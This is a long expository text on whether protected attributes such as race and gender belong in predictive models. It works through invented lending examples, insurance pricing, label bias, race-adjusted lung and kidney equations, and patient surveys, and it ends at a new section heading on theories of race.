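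The blind model's predictions are off by 4 points for most borrowers and by 16 for those whose files are unusual for their group. The averaged model's predictions are off by 10 points for everyone, too high in group 0 and too low in group 1. Its average prediction is 17% for group 0 and 23% for group 1, while the actual rates are 7% and 33%, so its group averages are further off than the blind model's. It also fails an overall calibration check that the blind model passed, because only 9% of the people whose predicted risk is 15% default.

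In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) build a price list in three steps: they sort customers into classes, combine the individual risk prices within each class, and then move money between classes with surcharges and rebates that cancel out. In these terms, the averaged model is the blind model plus a 6-point surcharge on people with thick files and a 6-point rebate for people with thin files.

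A transfer in the other direction could make each group pay for its actual risk on average without the lender looking at any applicant's group, but it would have to be large. The lender would treat thin files as a 41.7% risk and thick files as a risk of minus 1.7%, in effect paying people with thick files to borrow. Members of group 0 with thin files, whose risk is 15%, would pay for nearly three times that. Hansen and colleagues show that the smallest loss of accuracy needed to reach a given result for each group depends on how the groups are spread across the classes. If half of each group had thin files, no transfer could change the groups' averages.

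The choice of P\* matters too. Suppose a thin file added 30 points in group 1 instead of 10, which would raise that group's thin-file default rate to 55% and the overall rate to 28%. With equal weights, the averaged model would predict 25% overall, and the lender would lose money. Giving group 1 a weight of 60% would fix this. Lindholm and colleagues allow such adjustments, but the predictions then depend on weights that someone has to choose.

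Insurers also need to know each customer's group to train the first model, and many don't. Lindholm and colleagues therefore designed a neural network that takes only the unprotected inputs, produces a separate price for each possible group, and learns to predict the group where it is missing. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's group was known, and much more accurate when the group was missing for many customers.

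#### What "discrimination-free" covers

The method does less than its name suggests. The 6-point gap between the groups' average predictions remains, because members of group 1 more often have thin files, and the method does not address why. Lindholm and colleagues say they use "indirect discrimination" narrowly, to mean inferring the protected attribute from other inputs, and leave disparate impact aside. They also describe the averaging as a purely statistical step, which has a causal justification only if claims arise in a certain way. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the method removes the direct and indirect causal effects of the attribute. Averaging over g cannot do that in the credit example if past discrimination is why the files are thin.

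A price can also be free of this kind of inference and still fail the usual tests of fairness between groups. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) give an example with two ordinary traits. One determines a customer's expected claims and the other only how much the claims vary. The protected attribute makes no difference once both traits are known, but it has a correlation of 0.1 with the first and 0.9 with the second. The obvious price, the expected claim, fails independence because the first trait is correlated with the attribute. It also fails equalized odds and sufficiency.

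The sufficiency failure is less serious than it sounds. At any given price, the expected claim is the same whatever the customer's protected attribute, so the price is calibrated in the sense used for loans. Only the spread of the claims differs. Lindholm and colleagues also say, too strongly, that independence would force this insurer to charge everyone the same price. A price based on 0.9 times the first trait minus 0.1 times the second is independent of the attribute, and its correlation with the expected claim is 0.99. But customers would then pay more or less because of a trait that doesn't affect their expected claims.

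### The accuracy case for inclusion

Some researchers think the lender should use the aware predictions as they are. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and then treating people with similar risks similarly. Their main example is gender in COMPAS scores from Broward County. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, about as often as men with a five, while men with a seven reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who applied the same cutoff to everyone would therefore jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court upheld the use of gender.

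They derive the cutoff from costs and benefits. Suppose the lender earns $1,500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on a default. If r is the chance of default, a loan is worth making when

1,500 × (1 − r) > 6,000 × r

which means r < 20%. With the blind model, the lender approves everyone with a thick file, or 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. With the aware model, it approves all of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Its profit rises from $41,250 to $48,750 per 100 applicants. Each decision is right by the lender's own arithmetic, and yet no member of group 1 can get a loan, although three in four of those with thick files would repay.

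Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) propose a way to avoid this problem in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how people use predictions, for instance by setting different cutoffs for different groups, but not the predictions themselves. In the example, the lender could keep the 20% cutoff for group 0 and raise it to 30% for group 1. It would then approve everyone the blind model approves, plus the members of group 0 with thin files, and earn $45,000, which is more than it earns with the blind model.

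Using college admissions data, Kleinberg and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that including race can increase both equity and efficiency. This is possible when the same facts predict success differently in different groups. A college that wants a certain number of Black students can then choose better among Black applicants if its model knows their race. Including race doesn't have this advantage in the credit example, because a thin file adds 10 points in both groups, so the column leaves the ranking within each group unchanged. The proposal also requires institutions to be free to use different cutoffs by race, which US law now prohibits for both lenders and colleges.

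Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single cutoff is best only if mistakes are equally harmful for everyone, the decision-maker is neutral about risk, there is enough money or space to act on every favorable prediction, and one person's outcome doesn't much affect other people. They mention that jailing a Black defendant might do more harm to society than jailing a White one, which could justify separate cutoffs. In lending, approving a group that banks have long turned away might help its members build the credit files they lack, a benefit that is left out when each loan is evaluated separately.

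They also assume that the label records what people care about. They say arrests are a poor measure of crime because police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offenses. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less affected by this disparity. So the argument for giving COMPAS a gender column doesn't automatically extend to a race column.

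### The lending audit and a mortgage comparison

The fintech audit by Coots and colleagues tests the accuracy case more fully because it used real loans and the lender's own inputs. Besides the 2019 loans described earlier, the platform supplied data on 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including rejected ones. Among the 2019 loans, the default rate was 13.4% for Black borrowers and 10.7% for White borrowers, and 11.8% for men and 10.5% for women. Men and women paid almost the same average interest rate, 19.7% and 19.6%.

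Default rates alone cannot show whether the lender priced loans fairly. A lender that correctly approves everyone with a default risk below 10% will see a higher default rate in a group whose approved members mostly have risks of 9% than in one where most have risks of 3%. Coots and colleagues therefore compared returns, which should be similar across groups if interest rates match risk. They found that the platform earned less on loans to Black borrowers and to men.

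They checked two other explanations for this:

- The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so low returns might mean that it considered these borrowers safe. But its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest.
- Black borrowers and men might shop around more and accept only cheap offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant taking the loan they first asked for.

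The risk scores had errors like those of the researchers' own blind model. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

The aware model corrected these errors and would have approved fewer Black applicants and more women. Approval rates for the other racial groups would have risen by about 1 percentage point. Men's approval rate would have fallen by 0.5 percentage points, and their average interest rate would have risen by 0.3 points. Women's average interest rate hardly changed in the simulation, even though the blind model had overcharged them, perhaps because the newly approved women were riskier and paid higher rates.

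Because the race column in this model held estimates based partly on addresses, some of what it added may have been information about neighborhoods. The researchers used the same estimates to check calibration by race, so the audit shows that the column fixes errors for people with certain names and addresses, which is probably close to fixing them by race but not the same. A test based on returns also leaves out applicants who never got a loan. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could reject minority applicants at random and still pass it.

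The evidence from mortgage data is less clear. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports a simulation based on real mortgages in which restricting an algorithm's inputs did little to reduce disparities and could widen the gaps in price. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without race on US mortgage applications from 2021. They tested five common types of model and simulated a single lender with $1 billion to lend, which lends first to the applicants who look safest.

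Including race made almost no difference to accuracy for three of the five types of model. It slightly improved accuracy in random forests, which combine many decision trees, and had erratic effects in single decision trees. The simulated lender often rejected fewer Black applicants when the model included race. The random forest without race produced the highest expected loan value but a higher rejection rate for Black applicants. A simple probabilistic model with race had the lowest rejection rate for Black applicants.

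The models predicted whether a past lender had denied the application, because the public data do not record defaults. Samad and colleagues had to assume that every approved loan was repaid and every rejected applicant would have defaulted. If lenders had turned away Black applicants who would have repaid, a model that predicted lenders' decisions perfectly would turn them away too. The result is therefore not evidence that race helps lenders find Black borrowers who will repay. It is also unclear why including race led to fewer rejections, given that Black applicants had higher rejection rates in the data.

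### When the label is wrong

An error in the label that differs between groups is called label bias. Suppose staff at the invented lender are quicker to give up on late payers in group 1, and record defaults that they would have given members of group 0 time to avoid. Say this accounts for half of the 20-point difference, so that with equal treatment the default rate would be 0.05 + 0.10x + 0.10g. The training data are exactly the same as before, and so are the three models' predictions. Only the errors change:

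| Borrowers | Default rate with equal treatment | Aware error | Blind error | Averaged error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, thick file | 5% | 0 | +4 | +10 |
| Group 0, thin file | 15% | 0 | +16 | +10 |
| Group 1, thick file | 15% | +10 | −6 | 0 |
| Group 1, thin file | 25% | +10 | +6 | 0 |

The aware model reproduces the staff's behavior. It overestimates the risk of everyone in group 1 by 10 points, but it passes every calibration check because those checks use the same faulty records. All three models now have the same root-mean-square error, about 7.1 points. The aware model errs only on group 1, and the averaged model only on group 0.

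The tie occurs because exactly half of the difference is false. Among people with the same file, a blind model misses all of the true difference between the groups, while an aware model adds the false part. So including the column improves accuracy only if the true part is larger than the false part. Nobody can tell from the lender's data alone which is larger.

With some inputs the problem is worse, because the label makes a lower-risk person look higher-risk. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police. If neighborhood has little effect on crime itself, that person is also less likely to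 offend again. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will use the neighborhood to raise their score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, if the extra input has a linear effect in the model, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome whenever its correlations with the recorded label and with the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike on the other inputs. The correlation with the label can be calculated from the data, but estimating the correlation with the true outcome usually requires an assumption. When they applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they had to simulate who actually committed further crimes, and whether the model should include neighborhood depended on how they ran the simulation.

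The same reasoning applies to race if police watch Black people more closely. A Black defendant may then have committed fewer crimes than a White defendant with the same record, yet be more likely to be arrested again. A race column would improve predictions of arrests but could make predictions of crime worse.

The best-known case of label bias, the US health tool that used the cost of care to measure sickness, involved a model without a race column. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs, but that the Black patients were sicker. Adding race could not have fixed this, because the model already predicted costs about right for both groups, as it was trained to do. Using a label based on patients' health did help. Hospitals could make that change because they had records of illness as well as spending, whereas police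 have no equivalent record of the crimes they missed.

### When one group's records are worse

A group column can also correct a flaw in the data when the flaw is in the inputs rather than the label. Suppose a model predicts cancer from family history. In each of two equally large groups, 30% of people have a family history. Their risk is 10% and everyone else's is 2%, so the two groups have the same overall risk. Doctors have recorded every family history in group A but only a third of those in group B.

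In group A, a blank entry means no family history, and the risk is 2%. In group B, 20 of every 90 people with a blank entry have an unrecorded history, and the average risk is 3.8%. A blind model predicts 3% for everyone with a blank entry, so if the hospital offers screening only above 3.5%, none of them will be offered it. With an aware model, the hospital would offer screening to those in group B, because their predicted risk would be 3.8%.

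Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found that reported family history predicted colorectal cancer less well for Black participants than for White ones in a study of adults in the southern United States. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved its predictions for them and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could increase their access to screening.

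This is a good reason to include race, even though race does not reflect a trait of the patient here. In the invented example, the groups have the same cancer rates and family histories, and the column matters only because someone kept worse records for one group. The correction is also crude. It gives everyone in group B with a blank entry a risk of 3.8%, when 22% of them have a risk of 10% and the rest have a risk of 2%. Asking them about their relatives again would work better, and the race term would shrink to zero as the records improved.

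A large group term in a trained model may correct for poor records, as at the hospital, or copy a biased label, as at the lender whose staff gave up on some borrowers too soon. A developer needs new data to tell which. The hospital could interview a sample of patients about their families, and the lender could have someone review its default decisions without seeing which group the borrowers belong to.

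## Lung and kidney equations with and without race

Medicine has the best-documented record of removing race from formulas already in use. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi. Since 2019, medical societies have removed race from equations for lung function, kidney function, heart disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean. Medical students started the campaign to remove race, and it gained support after the murder of George Floyd.

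The lung equations are an unusually hard case because they predict how much air a patient's lungs would move if they were healthy, which nobody can observe in someone who is ill.

### How a lung test becomes a score

In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows as hard as possible into a machine that measures the air. One of the results is FEV1, the volume blown out in the first second. Tall people have bigger lungs and old people have weaker ones, so doctors compare the result with a reference equation, which predicts the FEV1 of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The comparison gives a z-score. In simplified form,

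z = (measured volume − predicted volume) / SD

where SD, the standard deviation, is the typical spread among healthy people. By convention, the lowest 5% of healthy people fall below the lower limit of normal, which is a z-score of −1.645. Some rules for jobs and disability payments use the measured volume as a percentage of the predicted one instead.

In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published the GLI-2012 equations, which predict lung function separately for White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people and use an average for everyone else. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* puts the lung function of Black people 12% to 15% below that of White people of the same age, sex and height.

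Suppose a Black man has an FEV1 of 2.9 liters, and the equations predict 3.4 liters for a Black man of his age and height and 4.0 liters for a White man, with an SD of 0.5 liters. His z-score is −1.0 by the Black equation, which is normal, but −2.2 by the White equation, which suggests disease.

### Race adjustment before 2012

John Hutchinson, an English physician who worked for a life insurance company, established the spirometer as a scientific instrument in the 1840s. He sorted his 2,130 subjects by occupation, social status and body type. Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery plantation doctor in the American South, sorted his subjects by race and reported a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lung capacity. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould measured Union soldiers and found a racial gap of 4% to 12%. *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues,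 2023), the official statement of the American Thoracic Society, points out that Gould ignored the poor nutrition, crowded camps and infections that formerly enslaved soldiers had endured. A statistician at the Prudential insurance company later cited small lungs as proof that Black people were inferior. The Black scholar Kelly Miller answered that social conditions affected their lungs.

The modern adjustment owes much to a 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana by Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill. They proposed a correction factor of 1.132, which lowers the volume expected of a Black worker by about 12%. They attributed the difference to body build and thought that social and economic factors "may be unimportant". Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, note that research on asbestos workers in 1974 also found no racial difference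 in the breathing capacity men needed for a given level of exercise. That finding gave employers little reason to use race in judging who was fit to work.

Race adjustment could also protect Black workers. In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration set a standard for workers exposed to cotton dust that included a 15% adjustment for Black workers, so that lung tests would not lead to discrimination in hiring. The agency acknowledged that other data suggested 8%. If a job requires 80% of the predicted volume, the man in the example passes with the Black equation, at 85%, but fails with the White one, at about 73%.

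The same adjustment hurts him if he is seeking compensation. In the 1990s, Black workers in Baltimore tried to join a class action over asbestos damage to their lungs. Lawyers for the company, Owens Corning, cited the medical societies' guidelines and argued that the workers did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. The judge rejected the argument in 1999.

In 1990, a survey of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada found that 53% did not adjust for race. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society began recommending race-specific equations in 2005.

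### Averaging the groups

GLI-Global, published in 2022, uses the same measurements as GLI-2012 but gives one prediction for everyone of a given age, sex and height. *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* reports that the sample of 74,187 people was 77.4% White and 4.8% African American. The developers weighted the data so that each of the four groups contributed equally, so an African American participant counts about 16 times as much as a White one. Without weighting, the pooled data would have produced an equation close to the GLI-2012 equation for White people.

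Both societies now recommend GLI-Global for all patients. Bhakta and colleagues argue that race-specific equations can make the effects of racism on the lungs look normal, and so delay diagnosis and treatment. They also argue that these equations encourage the belief that races differ by nature, although racial categories vary between countries and over time. But the workshop behind the statement was not unanimous, and some members worried about harms not yet measured. Bhakta and colleagues also describe GLI-Global as a "race composite", because its developers needed everyone's race to calculate the weights. Some of the racial labels came from investigators who assigned one race to everybody at a study site.

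### What an average implies about harmful exposures

The developers said that GLI-Global includes no assumption about how much of the racial gap comes from social conditions. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any averaged equation implicitly includes one, and they calculate the assumed share.

They start by splitting each person's lung function into two parts:

measured lung function = ideal lung function − deficit

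The ideal is what the person would have had without harmful exposures such as pollution, dangerous work or the effects of poverty. The deficit is what those exposures took away. The average gap between White and Black people then also has two parts:

gap = difference in average ideals + difference in average deficits

The share of the gap that comes from unequal exposures is called φ (phi):

φ = difference in average deficits / gap

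φ is the share of the gap that exposures explain. If Black people had the same average exposures as White people, the right prediction for their lungs would lie a fraction φ of the way from the Black equation to the White one. It would match the Black equation if φ is 0 and the White equation if φ is 1. White people's average exposures also do some harm, so this prediction does not describe lungs free of harmful exposure.

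An averaged equation also falls somewhere between the two, so it has an implied φ:

implied φ = (GLI-Global prediction − Black prediction) / (White prediction − Black prediction)

To estimate φ, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used lung tests from 9,878 adults in NHANES, a US health survey, from 2007 to 2012. They moved the predictions for each group toward the White ones in small steps to find the point where the resulting z-scores best matched those from GLI-Global. The implied φ was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. GLI-2012 has no category for Hispanic people, so Adibi and Sadatsafavi counted them as White, which left no gap between their predictions and the White ones to divide.

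An earlier paper by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others used the same survey to estimate that social and environmental factors explain 26.3% of the gap for Black adults and 6.6% of the gap for Asian adults. GLI-Global therefore treats these factors as more than twice as important for Black adults as the estimates suggest, and about six times as important for Asian adults.

For the man who blew 2.9 liters, the choice of φ decides whether his result is normal:

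| Reference | φ | Predicted FEV1 | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLI-2012, Black | 0% | 3.40 liters | −1.00 | Normal |
| Adjusted for measured exposures | 26.3% | 3.56 liters | −1.32 | Normal |
| GLI-Global | 62% | 3.77 liters | −1.74 | Low |
| GLI-2012, White | 100% | 4.00 liters | −2.20 | Low |

His result becomes abnormal once φ passes about 54%. (The example keeps the SD at 0.5 throughout. GLI-Global actually has a wider normal range, so some borderline patients would stay within it.)

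The 62% is a by-product of the weighting. If the developers had averaged only Black and White people, the prediction would be 3.7 liters and φ would be 50%. GLI-Global also includes two other groups. If both had the same lung function as White people, the average would be 3.85 liters and φ would be 75%. If both matched Black people, the average would be 3.55 liters and φ would be 25%. The implied effect of exposures on Black Americans therefore depends on the lung function of people in Asia, which has nothing to do with what Black Americans have been exposed to.

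A defender of GLI-Global could reasonably call it a common yardstick that assumes nothing about causes if doctors only used it to compare patients with one another or to follow one patient over time. Bhakta and colleagues say that its values do not represent ideal lung health. But once a clinic calls everyone below a cutoff abnormal, a Black patient's result depends on how much of the gap the equation treats as normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi say only that GLI-Global behaves "as if" φ were 62%, not that anyone believes it is.

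### How far to trust the 26%

The lower estimates of φ could be wrong in either direction. Exposures that nobody measured cannot explain any of the gap in a statistical model, and a survey of adults may record little about their childhoods. A presentation published by New York City lists premature birth, infections, nutrition, secondhand smoke, pollution, discrimination and stress among the early-life influences on the lungs. If Black children had more of these exposures and the survey missed them, the effect would be counted in the unexplained part of the gap. The opposite error is also possible, because lung disease can make people lose their jobs, so low income may partly be a result of weak lungs instead of a cause.

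Adjusting for height may also hide some of the social effect. In *Socioeconomic trajectory from birth to adolescence and lung function*, boys from better-off families had higher FEV1 at age 15, but adjusting for height reduced the difference from 132 milliliters to 27.5. If poverty stunts a child's growth, a reference equation that uses height predicts smaller lungs for the adult and counts them as normal. The gap that φ divides up excludes this loss because it compares people of the same height.

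Another problem is that nobody has measured the "ideal" term. The two parts must add up to the whole gap, so an estimate of 26.3% for exposures leaves 73.7%, or 0.44 liters in the example, for differences in ideal lungs. Those 0.44 liters are whatever remained after the researchers counted the exposures they had data on. Rossiter and Weill reasoned similarly in 1974 when they attributed a persistent gap to differences in the body.

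Attempts to find a physical explanation have had limited success. Researchers long assumed that Black people had shorter trunks, and so smaller chests, for their height. Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023), in *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, tested this on 6,984 people by adding sitting height to the equations. The predictions became slightly more precise, but the differences between groups remained. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* says that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function between populations, but that race is no substitute for it. So the ideals may differ between groups, but we don't know by how much.

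The data determine only the size of the gap. Adibi and Sadatsafavi's main point still holds despite these objections, since the implied φ can be calculated from three predictions with some subtraction. The comparison with 26.3% is weaker evidence that GLI-Global overcorrects, because the true φ could be well above that figure.

### Why predicting deaths did not settle it

Developers normally test a reference equation on healthy volunteers. That test doesn't help choose between these two equations, because GLI-Global is wrong on average for each group by design. Researchers therefore compared how well the two equations' z-scores predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths.

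Adibi and Sadatsafavi ran this comparison with a third equation that was deliberately absurd. It predicted the same FEV1 for everyone, regardless of age, sex, height or race. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For death within ten years, among people with lung disease or at risk of it, the results were:

- 0.604 with GLI-2012
- 0.640 with GLI-Global
- 0.787 with the absurd equation

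The absurd equation predicted death best because its score wasn't adjusted for age. A healthy 80-year-old blows out much less air than a 30-year-old with asthma and is much more likely to die within ten years, so her low score helps predict death even though her lungs are healthy. The three equations predicted symptoms, which depend less on age, about equally well. For wheezing in the past year, for example, the AUCs were 0.599, 0.605 and 0.597.

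Race could mislead in the same way. If Black patients die younger because of poverty or worse medical care, an equation that gives them lower scores will predict deaths better even if their lungs are healthy. Bhakta and colleagues concede that the outcome studies do not show that differences in lung function caused the differences in outcomes.

In 2012, Peter Burney and Richard Hooper showed that Black and White people with the same raw lung volume had the same risk of death. Later work found similar results for averaged equations, but not for race-specific ones. Raw volumes and averaged scores therefore met a criterion that fair machine learning calls sufficiency, which means that race adds no information about the outcome once the score is known. The researchers did not use that term, and none of the seven medical society documents that Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined cited any fairness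 research.

Evidence of lung disease is more persuasive than evidence on deaths from any cause. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies suggesting that race-adjusted equations can make doctors underestimate the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in Black patients and miss emphysema. These studies support moving away from φ = 0 but do not show how far.

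### Blind equations, aware scores

A race-averaged reference equation subtracts the same number from everyone, so differences between groups remain in the z-scores, which is easy to miss when the equation is called "race-neutral." A race-specific equation removes those differences by subtracting each group's own average, so healthy people have the same distribution of z-scores in every group.

With the invented numbers, healthy Black men of this age and height average 3.4 liters against a GLI-Global prediction of 3.77, so their average z-score is −0.74. The average for healthy White men is +0.46. If volumes follow a bell curve, about 18% of the healthy Black men fall below the cutoff, compared with 2% of the healthy White men. Under GLI-2012, 5% of each group would fall below it. GLI-Global's wider normal range would reduce the 18% and 2% figures, but the groups would still differ.

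Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, estimate that using the White equation for everyone could classify almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function.

Whether a lower score helps or harms someone depends on what it is for. Projections from US survey data suggest that a full switch to GLI-Global would have these effects:

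- **Diagnosis.** Findings of one broad type of breathing impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. More Black patients would get early treatment, and more would get a diagnosis they don't need.
- **Disability payments.** Black veterans would receive about $1.1 billion more a year and White veterans about $0.5 billion less.
- **Hiring.** Among adults who work with dust or fumes, about 754,000 Black adults would no longer meet the lung standard for firefighters, while 1.27 million White adults would newly meet it. Most of them will never apply to be firefighters.

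The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates. Ekström and Mannino point out that a low score can also make it harder for a patient to get needed treatment, because surgeons may consider it too risky to operate on weak lungs.

No single score can be ideal for every purpose while the gap exists. A doctor wants the same score to mean the same risk for every patient, which favors GLI-Global or raw volumes. An employer who rejects everyone below a cutoff will reject more Black applicants with GLI-Global, which the cotton dust adjustment was meant to prevent. Using different equations for different purposes would address this, but a Black worker could then be judged healthy enough to be refused compensation and too ill to be hired, or the reverse, depending on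 which equation each office used. A test of the job itself, such as climbing stairs with a hose, would not need a reference equation. Khazanchi and colleagues argue for something similar in disability ratings, because spirometry is weakly linked to a person's ability to work, whatever their race.

Their survey of the rules found that such formulas change slowly outside hospitals. Most US states use some edition of the American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment, and some laws require outdated editions. The guide's editors approved a switch to GLI-Global in July 2024, but the text still did not include it a year later. Federal rules on workplace safety and veterans' benefits still required race-based equations in some programs.

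### Kidney function and the transplant list

The kidney equations estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, so a high level in the blood suggests slow filtering. An equation turns the creatinine level, age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. Laboratories can also measure filtration directly, which is slower but lets researchers check the estimate.

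The widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black people have higher creatinine levels on average at the same rate of filtration. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* notes that the multiplier could overestimate how well Black patients' kidneys worked. That mattered most for transplants, because US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accruing time on the kidney waiting list when their eGFR falls to 20. If two patients had the same age, sex and creatinine level, the estimate might be 18 for a patient who is not Black and 20.9 for a patient who is, so the Black patient would have to get sicker before starting to accrue time.

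In July 2020 two US kidney organizations set up a task force to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing the options on accuracy, availability, consequences for care and other criteria. It recommended a new equation, published in 2021, that leaves race out. The developers removed the race multiplier and refitted the other coefficients. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that they refitted them because removing the multiplier alone would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function more.

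Refitting spreads the error across both groups, much as the blind lending model did. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2021 equation slightly overestimates kidney function in people who are not Black and underestimates it in Black people. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the average gap between the groups reversed in a European population. With the 2009 equation, participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had estimates 3.2 to 4.6 points higher than people of non-African descent, but 8.9 to 10.4 points lower without the race term.

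These shifts affected few diagnoses in that population, where the two equations agreed for about 99% of people. In the United States as a whole, the new equation reduced the estimated number of people with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. The effect on drug doses also seems small. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient* applied both equations to 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones and found minimal changes in dosing and eligibility.

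Besides changing the formula, the organization that runs the US transplant network required transplant centers to credit Black patients with the waiting time they would have accrued without the multiplier. Khazanchi and colleagues want a similar remedy for workers whose disability ratings were too low because of race-specific lung equations. They recognize that some workers will lose money under the new equations, and suggest accepting the old ones for a limited time.

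Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, may make the choice about race less important for kidney equations, because estimates based on it do not depend on race. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that a race-free equation using both cystatin C and creatinine is closer to measured filtration and has a smaller bias between racial groups than the one using creatinine alone. The cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not available everywhere. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine recommends using it more, but still supports the 2009 equation for creatinine, without separate values for Black patients.

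Lung specialists have no equivalent of measured filtration, because even a precise measurement of a patient's lungs does not show what those lungs would have been like under other conditions.

### Calculators that kept race

Two medical societies have refused to remove race from their calculators, one for the risks of thoracic surgery and the other for fractures caused by osteoporosis. They concluded that removing it would reduce accuracy disproportionately, which they considered unfair to underserved populations.

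These calculators predict recorded events, so their developers can measure how much less accurate they would be without race. Like the cancer model without race, a fracture calculator without it could underestimate some patients' risk and leave them untreated. This argument for keeping race depends on accurate records, and bone specialists disagree about it. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research reconsidered the use of race in fracture calculators, and in 2024 the board of the International Osteoporosis Foundation responded by defending the race-specific versions.

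### What patients and doctors prefer

The societies that removed race mostly did so without asking patients. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,750 US adults in September 2024. Of these, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out. Opposition was higher among Black (28.8%) and Hispanic (30.4%) respondents than among White and Asian respondents (about 17% each). The wording may have favored inclusion, since few people want their doctor to ignore information. But only 22.0% agreed with a separate statement that a doctor should not use their race under any circumstances.

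Respondents were less comfortable with some likely substitutes for race, which is awkward for developers who hope to use measures of social disadvantage instead. For a hypothetical cancer risk calculator, 8.8% were uncomfortable with the use of race, 22.3% with zip code and 39.3% with income. Fewer were uncomfortable if the doctor discussed how and why they were using race (8.3%) than if the doctor used it without asking (31.3%). Only 8.6% remembered being told that race had played a part in a medical decision about them.

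Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others found similar attitudes among 994 adults in 43 countries. Three quarters were comfortable with clinical calculators using race or ethnicity, and 87.9% were comfortable if their provider explained why. For lung tests, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% preferred the averaged ones.

*Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2024 survey of 66 lung specialists, nearly all at academic hospitals. Of these, 64% recommended race-neutral equations and 9% recommended only race-specific ones, whereas most clinicians in a 2021 survey had favored race-specific equations. Only 29% of the doctors contacted replied, and just one respondent was Black. About half of the respondents could correctly say how each kind of equation would change the scores of a Black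 and a White patient who were otherwise alike.

Practice has changed less than opinion. About 54% of the doctors said their laboratory had switched to a race-neutral equation. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which treats veterans and pays their disability benefits, about 30% of laboratories had switched before the department paused the transition.

Patients also objected to the racial and ethnic categories. In the multinational survey, 22.1% to 42.9% of respondents, depending on the calculator, did not see themselves in any of the groups the calculator offered.

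## How theories of race and gender bear on the choice of inputs

Medical societies often justified removing race from their equations by pointing out that race is a social category, not a biological one. That is a weak reason on its own, because a race variable may record how social conditions have affected people's lungs, which a doctor might want to know. Philosophers have developed several theories of what race and gender are, and each suggests a different interpretation of the race or gender term in a predictive model.

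In the invented lending example, members of group 1 default 20 percentage points more often than members of group 0 with the same kind of credit file. If the groups are races, the meaning of this gap depends on what kind of fact a person's race is.

The theories start from the claim that races have no essences, meaning no inherited traits that all and only the members of a race share and that explain how they behave. Mallon (2006), in *'Race'*, describes near-universal agreement on this among academics. Geneticists have found at least as much variation within racially labeled populations as between them. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, the word "race" then refers to.

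### Races as populations

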